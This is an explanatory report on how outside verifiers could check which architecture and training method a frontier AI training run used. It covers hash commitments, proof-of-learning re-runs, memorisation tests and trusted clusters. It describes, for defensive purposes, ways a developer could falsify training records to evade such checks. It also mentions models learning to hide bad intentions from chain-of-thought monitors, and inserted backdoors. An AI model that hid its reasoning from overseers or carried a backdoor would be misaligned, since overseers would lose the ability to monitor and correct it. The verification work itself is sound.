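# Verifying which architecture and training method a frontier training run used

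## What a verifier has to establish about a training run

To verify a training run, an outsider has to establish how an organisation built its AI model. This is necessary when a law or treaty permits some ways of building large models and forbids others. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead only with methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", and only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved them in writing. The treaty is a proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

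A whitelist like that covers a model's architecture (its layers, their sizes, and how information flows between them) and its training method (the procedure that sets its numerical weights). A permitted design is an architecture and training method that the rule in force allows. The prover is the developer or state that has to show it complied, and the verifier is whoever checks that claim without trusting the prover. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring large training runs through their chips, considers two relationships between prover and verifier: a government overseeing companies on its territory, and states overseeing each other.

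### One step, repeated

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer first mixes information between positions in the text, then processes each position separately.

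Training repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of cryptographic proofs for AI, divides the step into a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update.

In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers and the model assigns probabilities to the next tokens. The program compares these with the tokens that really came next and computes a loss, usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. A p of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.69. The backward pass then works through the same layers in reverse, using the chain rule of calculus, and yields the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last, the optimiser moves the weights. The simplest optimiser computes

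new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

Large runs normally use an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. The next training step depends on those averages as well as on the weights, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one moment) has to include the averages for anyone to repeat the step.

The architecture determines the forward pass and, through it, the backward pass. The training method determines the rest: the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate, and the data and its order. Both are written in code and configuration files before the first step, though engineers often change them during a run.

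A frontier run has at least two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers to problems, a grader scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or another model. Current models usually write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A line of code in the program that assembles the grader's input can determine whether the grader receives only the answer or the working too.

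RL, unlike pre-training, trains a model on its own outputs, so nobody can list the training data in advance. A developer can also add a module between training stages, so a verifier who examines only the first checkpoint can't establish the architecture of the last.

### Four claims inside one declaration

When a prover declares "we trained this model with a permitted design", it makes four claims, and good evidence for one claim can be useless for another.

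One claim to verify is that the run happened as declared, meaning that the stated training steps and data produced the stated checkpoints. The prover either hands over a training transcript, the record needed to repeat the run, or locks it away for later checking.

A verifier also has to establish that the model in question came from the inspected run, since a developer could carry out a compliant run for the inspectors and deploy a different model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that the weights resulted from training on the dataset. Weights are good evidence of origin because a chance match is practically impossible. According to Shavit, even the portion held on one chip, rounded to a single bit per number, has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values. But a prover could still fake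 the origin deliberately, for instance by reporting one long run as several short ones and presenting the final weights of each as the random starting point of the next. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

The verifier must also check the claim that the design is permitted. Even if the record of the run is accurate, the verifier has to compare it with the text of a rule, because cryptography can show that a given program ran but not whether that program counts as a "transformer" under Article IV.

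The last claim is that no other run took place, and inspecting the declared run cannot support it. In Shavit's approach, the prover accounts for what its chips did until they have no capacity left for a forbidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says that special monitoring hardware, by keeping accounts of computation, could support claims that certain operations did not happen. Such accounts cover only chips that the verifier knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms, names secret data centres as the most difficult challenge.

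### Hash commitments

Most of the methods in this field rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a scheme for checking training with hashing steps that take little compute, explicitly assumes that the cheating trainer has limited computing power and cannot find collisions.

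A prover can therefore hash its code, settings and ordered data on the first day and give the verifier only the fingerprints. Months later, in a room that both sides trust, it produces the files, and the verifier hashes them again to confirm that they are the same ones. (If a file is short enough to guess, such as a settings file with a dozen options, the verifier could simply hash every possibility. The prover prevents this by adding a random string before hashing.)

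The hash commitment shows that a file existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. Committing to data and settings before training still helps, because the prover does not yet know what weights will result and so cannot tailor a false record to fit them. Shavit notes that this does not obviously extend to online RL, where the model generates its data during training. Two of the rules below apply at the RL stage.

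### The wording of the rule

Scher observes that how easy it is to classify what chips are doing depends on how a restriction defines the forbidden activity. The same is true of classifying designs, as four possible rules show.

A limit on parameters (weights) constrains much less than it seems to, though it looks like the easiest rule to check because a verifier can open the file and count them. For example, the designer of a 60-layer transformer could make a block of 20 layers run four times for each token instead of once. Each token would then pass through 120 layers' worth of computation, with no change in the parameter count. The limit also doesn't restrict the training method.

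A cap on the share of reinforcement learning (RL) in a training run has to define both RL and how its share is measured. Shavit lists the fraction of steps trained by RL among the properties that a verifier could determine, but that fraction can differ from RL's share of the computation. Suppose a run has 1,000,000 pre-training steps and 20,000 RL steps, and each RL step uses 25 times as much computation because the model has to write long answers first. RL then makes up 2% of the steps and a third of the computation. The rule also has to specify whether writing the answers counts as training. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues includes reinforcement-based optimisation in "pre-training" if it comes before the model's adaptation to particular tasks, so a cap that applied only to post-training would miss it. A developer might also sample many answers, keep the best ones and train on them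 by ordinary next-token prediction, which would have much the same effect as RL without being called RL.

A ban on graders that read the chain of thought is meant to protect a means of oversight. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) explains that overseers can read a model's working and step in when it expresses a worrying intention. Penalising particular content in the working puts that at risk. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), the penalty pressures models to hide bad intentions while the underlying behaviour stays the same. An OpenAI researcher makes the same point about using a chain-of-thought monitor as a source of reward in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

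The industry's existing norm is too vague to verify. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an association of AI developers, advises them, "all else equal", to prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". With that qualifier, no inspector could establish a breach. "The grader's input shall contain only the final answer" is much better, because someone can trace that input through the code. Some cases remain hard, such as whether a program that penalises long chains of thought without looking at the words counts as "reading" them, but a drafter can settle those one by one. The more precise wording does not guarantee results, however. The FAR.AI talk warns that training may still shape the chain of thought indirectly, so a developer could follow the rule exactly and still end up with a model whose chain of thought is misleading.

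A ban on "novel" architectures is the hardest of the four to apply, because someone has to decide what an architecture should be compared with and as of which date. Scher suggests reviewing the training code on monitored clusters to make sure that every algorithm was either previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI, but someone would still have to judge what counts as "known" or "irrelevant". A whitelist is an improvement because the reviewer compares code with its entries instead of searching the whole literature for precedents. However, people can still disagree about how specific the entries should be. An entry for "transformer" arguably covers a transformer with a looped block, while an entry that specifies every layer would need an amendment for each harmless adjustment. Scher and colleagues partly address this by having the treaty's technical body pre-approve a set of small changes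 that a developer may make during a run.

They also remark that arms-control treaties favour numerical caps because these prevent disputes over wording. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. An architectural rule can also use a number. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), following work at Google DeepMind, proposes measuring opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything readable along the way. The looped block above would increase this depth without changing the parameter count. But the figure depends on how it is calculated, since rewriting the same computation in another form can shorten the chain. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to publish their method and also apply it to openly available models,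 so that they can report depth as a multiple of a known model's. This seems a far better basis for a rule about hidden reasoning than the word "novel".

### Who has to be checked

How strong the evidence must be depends on the prover. The easiest case is a law-abiding firm that makes a mistake. For example, an engineer might reuse an old grading template that pastes the model's whole output into the grader's prompt, so that the firm breaks the rule for three weeks without knowing it. Nobody has forged anything, so a competent reader with complete records will probably catch the mistake.

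Shavit's framework assumes a worse case, the "covert adversary", a prover that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Against such a prover, the verifier needs only a high enough chance of detection, not certainty. The verifier also has an advantage, because the prover must commit to a false account of the run before it knows which tests the verifier will apply. However, Shavit allows that the prover may use more computation on the forgery than the original run required, for example by doing the run twice.

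The hardest prover to verify is a state that physically controls its chips. Shavit reports that hardware-security specialists generally believe an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation (its signed statement about the software it is running), although the tampering may leave damage that an inspector can see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing, the commercial technology for running code on data that stay hidden, is probably adequate for commercial models. He would not rely on current versions to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. A state may also own undeclared chips.

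Scher adds rogue academics and small groups to the list of possible violators. They may well invent a forbidden method unnoticed. He cites a study by Barnett which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100s (a standard AI chip), or their equivalent, to develop. Using a forbidden method at frontier scale takes far more chips, and large clusters are much harder to hide.

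### Why provers keep designs secret

A verifier could settle many of these questions by reading everything, but provers have reasons to refuse. According to Harack, the main ones are that companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. The verifier may also need to keep the details of its tests secret, because a prover that knows them can build something that passes the tests and defeats their purpose.

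OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how little outsiders can currently learn about a frontier model's architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, recounts press reports that part of the model sends information through the same layers repeatedly, so that some of its reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and the company's chief scientist promised more details of the architecture later. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Even Raschka (2026), a specialist, worked from "architecture rumors" in a long technical account, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

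Davies and Bearman would give qualified third parties access to the relevant specifications. Redwood Research thinks an outsider could verify a reported depth without seeing the architecture, through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel. That may be enough for a firm that makes mistakes, but it is a weak check on a state that chooses who is interviewed.

### A running example

The methods in the following sections are easier to compare against a single case. Suppose the rule in force permits one design:

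- a dense transformer, in which every weight takes part in processing every token and each layer runs once per token;
- reinforcement learning up to a tenth of the run's total FLOP, counting the computation that goes into writing answers;
- graders that receive the final answer and never the chain of thought.

A prover files a declaration that matches this design in every respect. It might be cheating in any of three ways.

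| Violation | What the prover declares | What really happened | Claim that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden recurrent module | 60 layers, each run once per token | A block of 20 layers ran four times per token | The run happened as described |
| Grader that reads the chain of thought | The grader saw final answers only | The grader also saw the working and marked down certain content | The run happened as described |
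| Undeclared run | One compliant run | That run took place as declared, on text that a secret model of forbidden design had written | No other run took place |

The recurrent module changes the computation, so every forward pass takes more work than the declared architecture needs, both in training and whenever anyone uses the model. With the grader, the architecture is as declared and the weights file has the same shape as an honest one. The differences are some text in another model's input during the RL stage and the effect of that text on the scores.

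A prover can train a secret model in an undeclared run, then use text written by that model to train the declared one. This technique, known as distillation, passes on some of the secret model's abilities. Developers routinely train on text that other models wrote, so the presence of such text doesn't show that a prover has hidden a run. Scher and colleagues include data generation among the methods their treaty covers, and a rule could require provers to declare where machine-written text came from. But a prover that hides a training run will also lie about its data, and the verifier can repeat every step of the declared run and match every fingerprint without finding a fault.

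## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

A verifier can check a training record by repeating the computation and comparing the results. Repeating every run in full would be too expensive, since a government that did so would spend as much on computing as all the AI developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn something about a whole run by repeating a small part of it.

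### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the procedure that later methods build on. They designed it to settle who owns a model. If a thief copies a model's weights and claims them, only the real owner can produce the training history. The procedure also lets a developer check work it has outsourced to machines it doesn't control.

During training, the prover saves the weights every k steps. It also records which data went into each batch, a hash of those data, and the settings in use. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The verifier works through four steps:

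1. It checks the starting weights, which must either look like random numbers from the distribution that the prover named or come from an earlier model with a proof of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the segments with the largest movements in each pass over the data.
3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the k training steps with the recorded data and settings.
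4. It measures the distance between the weights it obtained and the weights in the record, and accepts the segment if that distance is at most ε.

The tolerance ε (Jia and colleagues write δ) allows for numerical noise, the small differences that chips introduce when they repeat the same calculation. The distance between the repeated and recorded endpoints means little by itself, so Choi and colleagues divide it by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the repeat ends 0.2 units from the recorded endpoint, the error is 2%.

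Jia and colleagues tested the procedure on two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 78,000 steps on 50,000 images. When they repeated the whole ResNet-20 run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, noise built up until the new weights were about 96% as far from the originals as an unrelated model's would be. When they repeated single steps, the distance was 0.1% of an unrelated model's. Saving one checkpoint per pass over the data, as many developers already do, kept the distance well below that of an unrelated model. Short segments therefore suit a verifier better, because they take less compute to repeat and because a longer repeat drifts too far to prove anything.

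Re-running the parts where the weights moved most makes sense against a thief who has only the final weights and wants to forge a plausible history using less compute than training would take. Honest training tends to move the weights in small amounts, while such a forgery will probably contain jumps. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less compute than the original run. Researchers later defeated the original proof-of-learning check using less compute than training requires.

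### A developer that lies about its own run

A regulator needs to catch a prover who trained the model but lies about how, rather than one who stole it. Shavit calls this task proof-of-training-transcript. The transcript consists of the training settings (including the random seed and the loss function), the data batches in order, and a series of checkpoints. A spoof is a transcript that differs substantially from the true one in its data or settings.

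He defines a protocol as a set of rules for how the prover trains and reports, plus a procedure for the verifier. The verifier must accept a true transcript with high probability. The protocol is J-efficient if the verifier's procedure takes at most J time, and F-hard if no method of making spoofs that runs in less than F time gets past the verifier with a probability above a set limit. A regulator wants J to be a small fraction of the time training takes and F to be several times that time.

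Checking a developer's training record is harder than proof-of-learning, where the adversary is a model thief, for two reasons. First, the thief has to invent a training history, while the developer has the true one, with every checkpoint, and can start its forgery from there. Second, to keep a forbidden design, the developer may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. A protocol that makes forgery as expensive as training is good enough against thieves, who could train their own model for the same money, but it may not deter such a developer.

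A developer that pays for a second, compliant run can hand over an accurate transcript of that run instead of the one that produced the model it uses. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the last checkpoint in the transcript with the model in use, or with snapshots of the weights that the chips logged during training.

Shavit left provably secure protocols as an open problem, and Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics and a first proposal. Those tests also address a narrower problem, proof-of-training-data, which concerns only what data a model learned from.

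### How many segments to check

Suppose that a share q of the segments in a record is false. A verifier who picks one segment at random picks an honest one with probability 1 − q. After n independent picks, the chance that all of them were honest is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of having found at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 1% and n = 300, this comes to 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With n = 100 it is 63%.

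The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so a verifier can check a very long run by re-running a small share of it, provided the prover divides it into enough segments. Re-running 300 segments is 30% of the work if the run is divided into 1,000 segments, but only 1% if the same run is divided into 30,000. More segments require more storage, however, because the prover has to save more checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, trained with Adam and stored at four bytes per number, each checkpoint takes about 12 terabytes (the weights plus two running averages for each weight), so 30,000 checkpoints take about 360 petabytes.

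*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning experiments, reduces this burden by having the verifier draw segments during training. At the end of each pass over the data, the trainer combines the hashes of that pass's checkpoints, pair by pair, into a single hash and publishes it. The verifier then draws its segments, and the trainer keeps those and deletes the rest. A frontier developer may go through most of its data only once, so it would have to do this at shorter intervals.

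The formula makes assumptions about the cheat, and a prover will try to break them.

First, the prover must commit to the whole record, including any false segments, before the verifier randomly draws which segments to open. A prover that can predict the draw needs to be honest only in those segments, so the random numbers must come from something that did not exist at the time of the commitment. *SciCheck* suggests the next block of a public ledger. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for others, proposes a public service that issues random numbers on a schedule, though its working prototype generated them locally after the commitment. Even then, the prover must not be able to prepare several records and choose among them after seeing the draw.

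The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If this works only half the time, perhaps because the lie is small enough to fit within ε, then 300 checks at q = 1% have a 78% chance of success instead of 95%.

The most important assumption is about q, the fraction of segments that were falsified. In the running example, a prover that looped a 20-layer block throughout training has falsified every segment. The declared code runs the block only once, so re-running any segment gives different weights and the first check fails. The forbidden grader that reads the chain of thought is harder to detect. Suppose a run has 1,000,000 pre-training steps and 20,000 RL steps, and the prover used the grader for a quarter of the RL stage. That is about 0.5% of all steps, and 300 checks spread evenly over the run would have about a 77% chance of catching it. If the verifier samples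 only from the RL stage, q rises to 25% and 11 checks are enough for a 95% chance. A verifier should therefore sample each stage separately, according to the rules that apply to it.

Random sampling is least effective when the record contains a single break. Xia and colleagues explain that a corrupted state doesn't make the later steps invalid, because the prover can compute each one correctly from the state before it. A prover could train a model in secret for months, insert the result at one point in an otherwise honest record, and continue training properly from there. Only one segment in 30,000 would be false, and checking 300 at random would find it 1% of the time. The verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

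### What a model remembers of its recent data

Choi and colleagues found such a test in a habit of language models. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They define memorisation of a text d by a model with weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

M is the model's average loss on held-out text minus its loss on a given text d, so if those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, M is 0.2. Between one checkpoint and the next, M rises most for the text that the model trained on in that interval. The verifier samples a small part of the text that the prover claims to have used in a segment, computes M at the checkpoints before and after it, and looks for this rise. If the rise is missing, the model probably didn't train on that text in that segment.

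A variant estimates how much of the declared text the prover skipped. It ranks held-out texts by their rise in M and sets a cutoff that a tenth of them fall below. Texts that the model trained on should seldom fall below it. If the prover skipped half of a segment's text, that half behaves like held-out text and a tenth of it falls below the cutoff, so at least 5% of the segment does. Dividing the share of the segment below the cutoff by 10% gives an upper bound on the fraction skipped, in this case 50% or a little more.

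These tests need only forward passes, which take about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The verifier computes four sets of losses on 1% samples (the segment's text at two checkpoints, some held-out text, and some text from the rest of the run). This takes 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the training compute, not counting any retraining.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose makers had released the exact order of the training data. They then used GPT-2 to simulate four ways of cheating, and repeated some of the tests on Pythia.

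| Cheat | What the record hides | What the tests found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gluing two runs together | All the training before the second run joins the record | The weights jumped at the join, and memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly |
| Filling the gap with averages of two checkpoints | The same, without one large jump | Validation loss could look normal, but the usual memorisation was missing |
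| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's text | Less training than declared | The upper bound separated all three levels from honest training on GPT-2, but was loose on the smallest Pythia model |
| Adding text to one segment (50% more web text, or 5% of computer code) | Training on undeclared data | The memorisation test saw nothing; the weights moved unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed the cheat |

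The last row matters most to a regulator, who will usually care more about what a developer concealed than about what it left out. The memorisation test can't work in that case because the verifier doesn't have the hidden text. Choi and colleagues therefore use the tests that take little compute to choose which segments to re-run. They apply these tests to every segment, along with checks for sudden changes in validation loss and in the distance the weights moved. The verifier then re-runs the suspicious segments and a few random ones. The random ones are necessary because a prover that added text to every segment would raise all the distances together, so no single segment would stand out.

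A prover can still add a modest amount of text to a few segments without being caught by the sieve or, most likely, by the random draw. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), since a few examples may be enough for either. It also misses small direct changes to the weights, and they suspect that a prover could mask larger cheats by misreporting its settings. Memorisation weakens towards the end of training as the learning rate falls. By then it had almost vanished in the 70-million-weight model but was still clear in the billion-weight model. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but it is based on four small ones.

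The tests are also nearly useless for checking an architecture. A model with a looped block presumably remembers recent text much as an ordinary transformer does, so the model with the hidden module in the running example would pass all the memorisation tests. Re-running a segment with the declared code exposes the module. In the GPT-2 experiment, which had 18 segments, each re-run would use between 5% and 6% of the original training compute, more than four times as much as all the memorisation tests combined.

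### Committing before the run

A verifier can make forgery harder by restricting which runs count as valid. Shavit's rule that starting weights come from a short seed is one such restriction. Choi and colleagues go further by requiring the seed to be computed from the training data. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes, adds a short random number of its own, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed then determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data.

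The seed depends on both the training data and a random number. If the prover later alters one character of one document, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the whole data order. The checkpoints from the real run will then no longer match the order that the altered dataset implies, and the memorisation tests can reveal the mismatch. The random number lets an honest developer train several times on the same data with different seeds. Choi and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that finding a second dataset whose seed leads to the same final weights would take an impractical number of attempts.

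Shavit also proposes that the prover commit to its settings and batches at the start of training. For a rule about permitted designs, the commitment should be complete and include the model code. Xia and colleagues removed parts of their commitment scheme one at a time and found that a provider could swap the underlying model unnoticed if there was no fingerprint of the agreed specification, and could train on undeclared data if there were no fingerprints of the batches. Their checkpoints store the optimiser's averages, the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the dataset, and the state of the random-number generator, because any of these can affect the rest of the training run.

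Training runs rarely go to plan, and engineers who see a problem partway through will want to change the learning rate or the mix of data. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrive in instalments, with a new seed for each, provided that each instalment is too large for the prover to try every order. Changes to settings could be handled in the same way. The prover would file an amendment before each change takes effect, and the verifier would treat the segments on either side of it as candidates for re-running.

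Secret tests add some uncertainty for the prover. Shavit compares them to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods for inspecting nuclear sites. Because the prover commits to its record first, the verifier can check an old record with a test invented years later. However, a prover will want to read any program that accesses its weights, to check that the program doesn't leak them. The verifier can let the prover read the test only after the record is sealed, but that prover will then be ready for it next time.

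### Reinforcement learning

Committing to the training data in advance protects a record because the prover fixes the data before it knows the weights they will be used to update. Reinforcement learning (RL) removes this protection because the current weights generate the data for the next update. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude RL from their protocol, along with methods that train several models at once. Committing to the data one batch at a time doesn't solve the problem, because by the time the prover commits to a batch of answers, it already has the weights that produced them.

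The answers depend on the problem set, the grader's code and weights, the sampling settings, and the random seeds, and the prover can still commit to all of these. The verifier can then choose how much to repeat.

The option that needs the least compute is to repeat only the optimiser's update, taking the recorded answers and scores as given. This would show that the weights follow from the scores, but it wouldn't reveal the forbidden grader in the running example, because the prover really used the recorded scores.

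The verifier could also re-run the committed grader on a sample of the recorded answers, giving it only the final answers. This check looks worthwhile because if the real grader had marked down certain content in the chain of thought, some recorded scores would be lower than those the committed grader gives. The prover couldn't raise those scores in the record, because they would then no longer match the optimiser's updates. Together, the two checks would make such penalties hard to hide, provided that the committed grader gives the same answer the same score each time.

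A prover might instead discard answers before grading because it dislikes their working. To detect this, the verifier has to regenerate the answers from the committed seeds. Generating answers is the part of RL that takes the most computation (in the earlier example, an RL step took 25 times as much as a pre-training step). The answers are also hard to reproduce exactly, since a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it.

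### A cluster that both sides trust

Re-running a segment requires the data, the code and the weights, which provers want to keep secret. Shavit proposes doing it on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have reason to trust, with no connection to the outside world. The prover brings the files it has committed to into the cluster, and only the verdicts of the checks leave it. The cluster checks the files against their hashes, re-runs the chosen segments, and reports whether they passed. The verifier can then use the same machines to run programs that test the transcript against the rule, for instance by measuring what fraction of the steps used RL.

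According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running in a mutually trusted data centre can verify practically every property of a training run, including the architecture, the settings and the data. That seems right for any property that affects the result of a computation the cluster repeats. But re-running doesn't verify where the data came from, so the undeclared run in the running example would go unnoticed here too.

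The verifier's cluster can be much smaller than the prover's, because a cluster with 1% of the chips can repeat 1% of the run in the time the whole run took. But it must be large enough to hold the model, and its chips must behave enough like the prover's for the results to agree. Shavit expects that maintaining compatible clusters could be quite difficult. If the prover uses its own proprietary chips, the verifier might be unable to build a compatible cluster without the prover's help, and would then be trusting hardware that the prover supplied.

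Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the amount of re-running done at a neutral site. The verifier asks the prover to re-run a suspicious segment on the prover's own machines and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier then picks one of the resulting shorter segments and asks again, until the remaining segment is small enough for the verifier to re-run.

*Verde* (2025) uses the same idea to settle disputes between two parties who have both run a training program and disagree about the result. A referee finds the first checkpoint at which their records differ. Both parties re-run the segment before it with finer checkpoints, and they repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step. If they save N checkpoints at each level, each party has to repeat a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the run. With N = 100, that is just over 1%, and the checkpoints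 take up a few terabytes of storage. The referee does very little work. The drawback for a treaty is that someone other than the prover must also have carried out the whole run.

### Tests on language models

Since 2025, several groups have tried or proposed checks of this kind for language models. Some keep the core of proof-of-learning but change who re-runs the training or when. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats segments between states that the provider has committed to. *PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check each training step during the run to catch a backdoor early. Repeating every step would double the computation, so the auditor instead relies on the fact that backdoor training affects a model's last layers most. A verifier checking the architecture can't count on that pattern.

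Xia and colleagues probably ran the most complete recent test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted three errors: a false loss, a false figure for the size of an update, and a skipped update. A separate program then drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the record gave an update of zero and the re-run gave 0.085. When they had the program check the other two errors, it rejected those too, and it passed an accurate record. In separate trials on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, they repeated 2,100 steps and matched every number exactly, so ε could be zero.

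The audit took 145 seconds and the training took 363. That is a long time to check eight steps out of a hundred, but the program had to replay 34 steps in all, because it reaches each chosen step by working forward from an earlier checkpoint. In a longer run, the audit should take a smaller fraction of the training time, since the number of checks needn't grow with the number of steps.

Xia and colleagues also tested whether a verifier should first check steps that seem unusual, as Jia and colleagues did with large movements. They calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of finding a planted false step, using knowledge of where those steps were that a real verifier wouldn't have. They then timed audits of that size on a 1.5-billion-weight model. When the false steps used a learning rate four times too high, favouring unusual steps cut the audit time by 49% with five false steps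 and by 67% with ten. When the false steps were five skipped updates, which looked ordinary, favouring unusual steps raised the audit time by 38%. A verifier who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect should therefore keep a good share of its checks random.

This experiment tested LoRA, a limited form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Training Witnesses* covers pre-training. Its checking program runs alongside the trainer's own, takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update, and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. It caught omissions and substitutions, as well as additions of undeclared text, which the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues mostly misses. For a model of 2 billion weights on two chips, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. But the replay takes place on the trainer's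 own computer, and the scheme assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter the checking program. That assumption may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, which is the scheme's intended use, but it would be risky to make about a state.

These experiments were all far below frontier scale. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is about 1,500 times higher, and its ban begins at 150,000 times the compute of that run. The sampling arithmetic will be the same at any size, but it is less certain that re-runs will still match the original. Xia and colleagues got exact matches using the same type of chip and the same software as the original training, with a model that fit on one chip, whereas a frontier run spreads each step over many thousands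 of chips.

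## Making training repeatable enough to check

Two computers can run the same training code on the same data, from the same starting weights, and finish with different weights. The way chips round numbers when adding them causes this, even without any mistake or dishonesty. A frontier run has many more places where rounding can differ than the single-chip runs that Xia and colleagues matched exactly.

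### Why the order of addition matters

A chip stores each number with limited digits, so it has to round after every addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

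Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, (10^8 + 10^−6) − 10^8 comes to 0, while 10^8 − 10^8 + 10^−6 comes to 10^−6.

Training consists largely of sums with thousands of terms, and three things determine the order in which the hardware adds them. The first is the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). A kernel often divides a long sum among the GPU's many processors and then adds the partial results. The software picks a kernel based on the shape of the input, so changing the batch size can change the order, as can updating the software. The second is the type of chip, because each generation's multiplication circuits add a fixed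 number of products at a time. The third is the communication software, which determines the order in which the many chips sharing a run add up the gradients each has computed.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) separates such differences in set-up from true randomness. If the set-up stays the same, most kernels add in the same order every time. The exception is atomic addition, in which each processor adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order depends on things like memory delays and temperature, so it can change between two runs on the same chip, even if a verifier copies the set-up exactly.

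### Why a tolerance is not enough

A rounding error slightly changes the weights, so the next training step computes a slightly different gradient. If each step enlarged the difference by 1%, a difference of one part in ten million would grow to 0.2% after 1,000 steps and to about 80% after 1,600.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but the weights from different types grew further apart throughout training. They note that models trained on different chips can be equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions.

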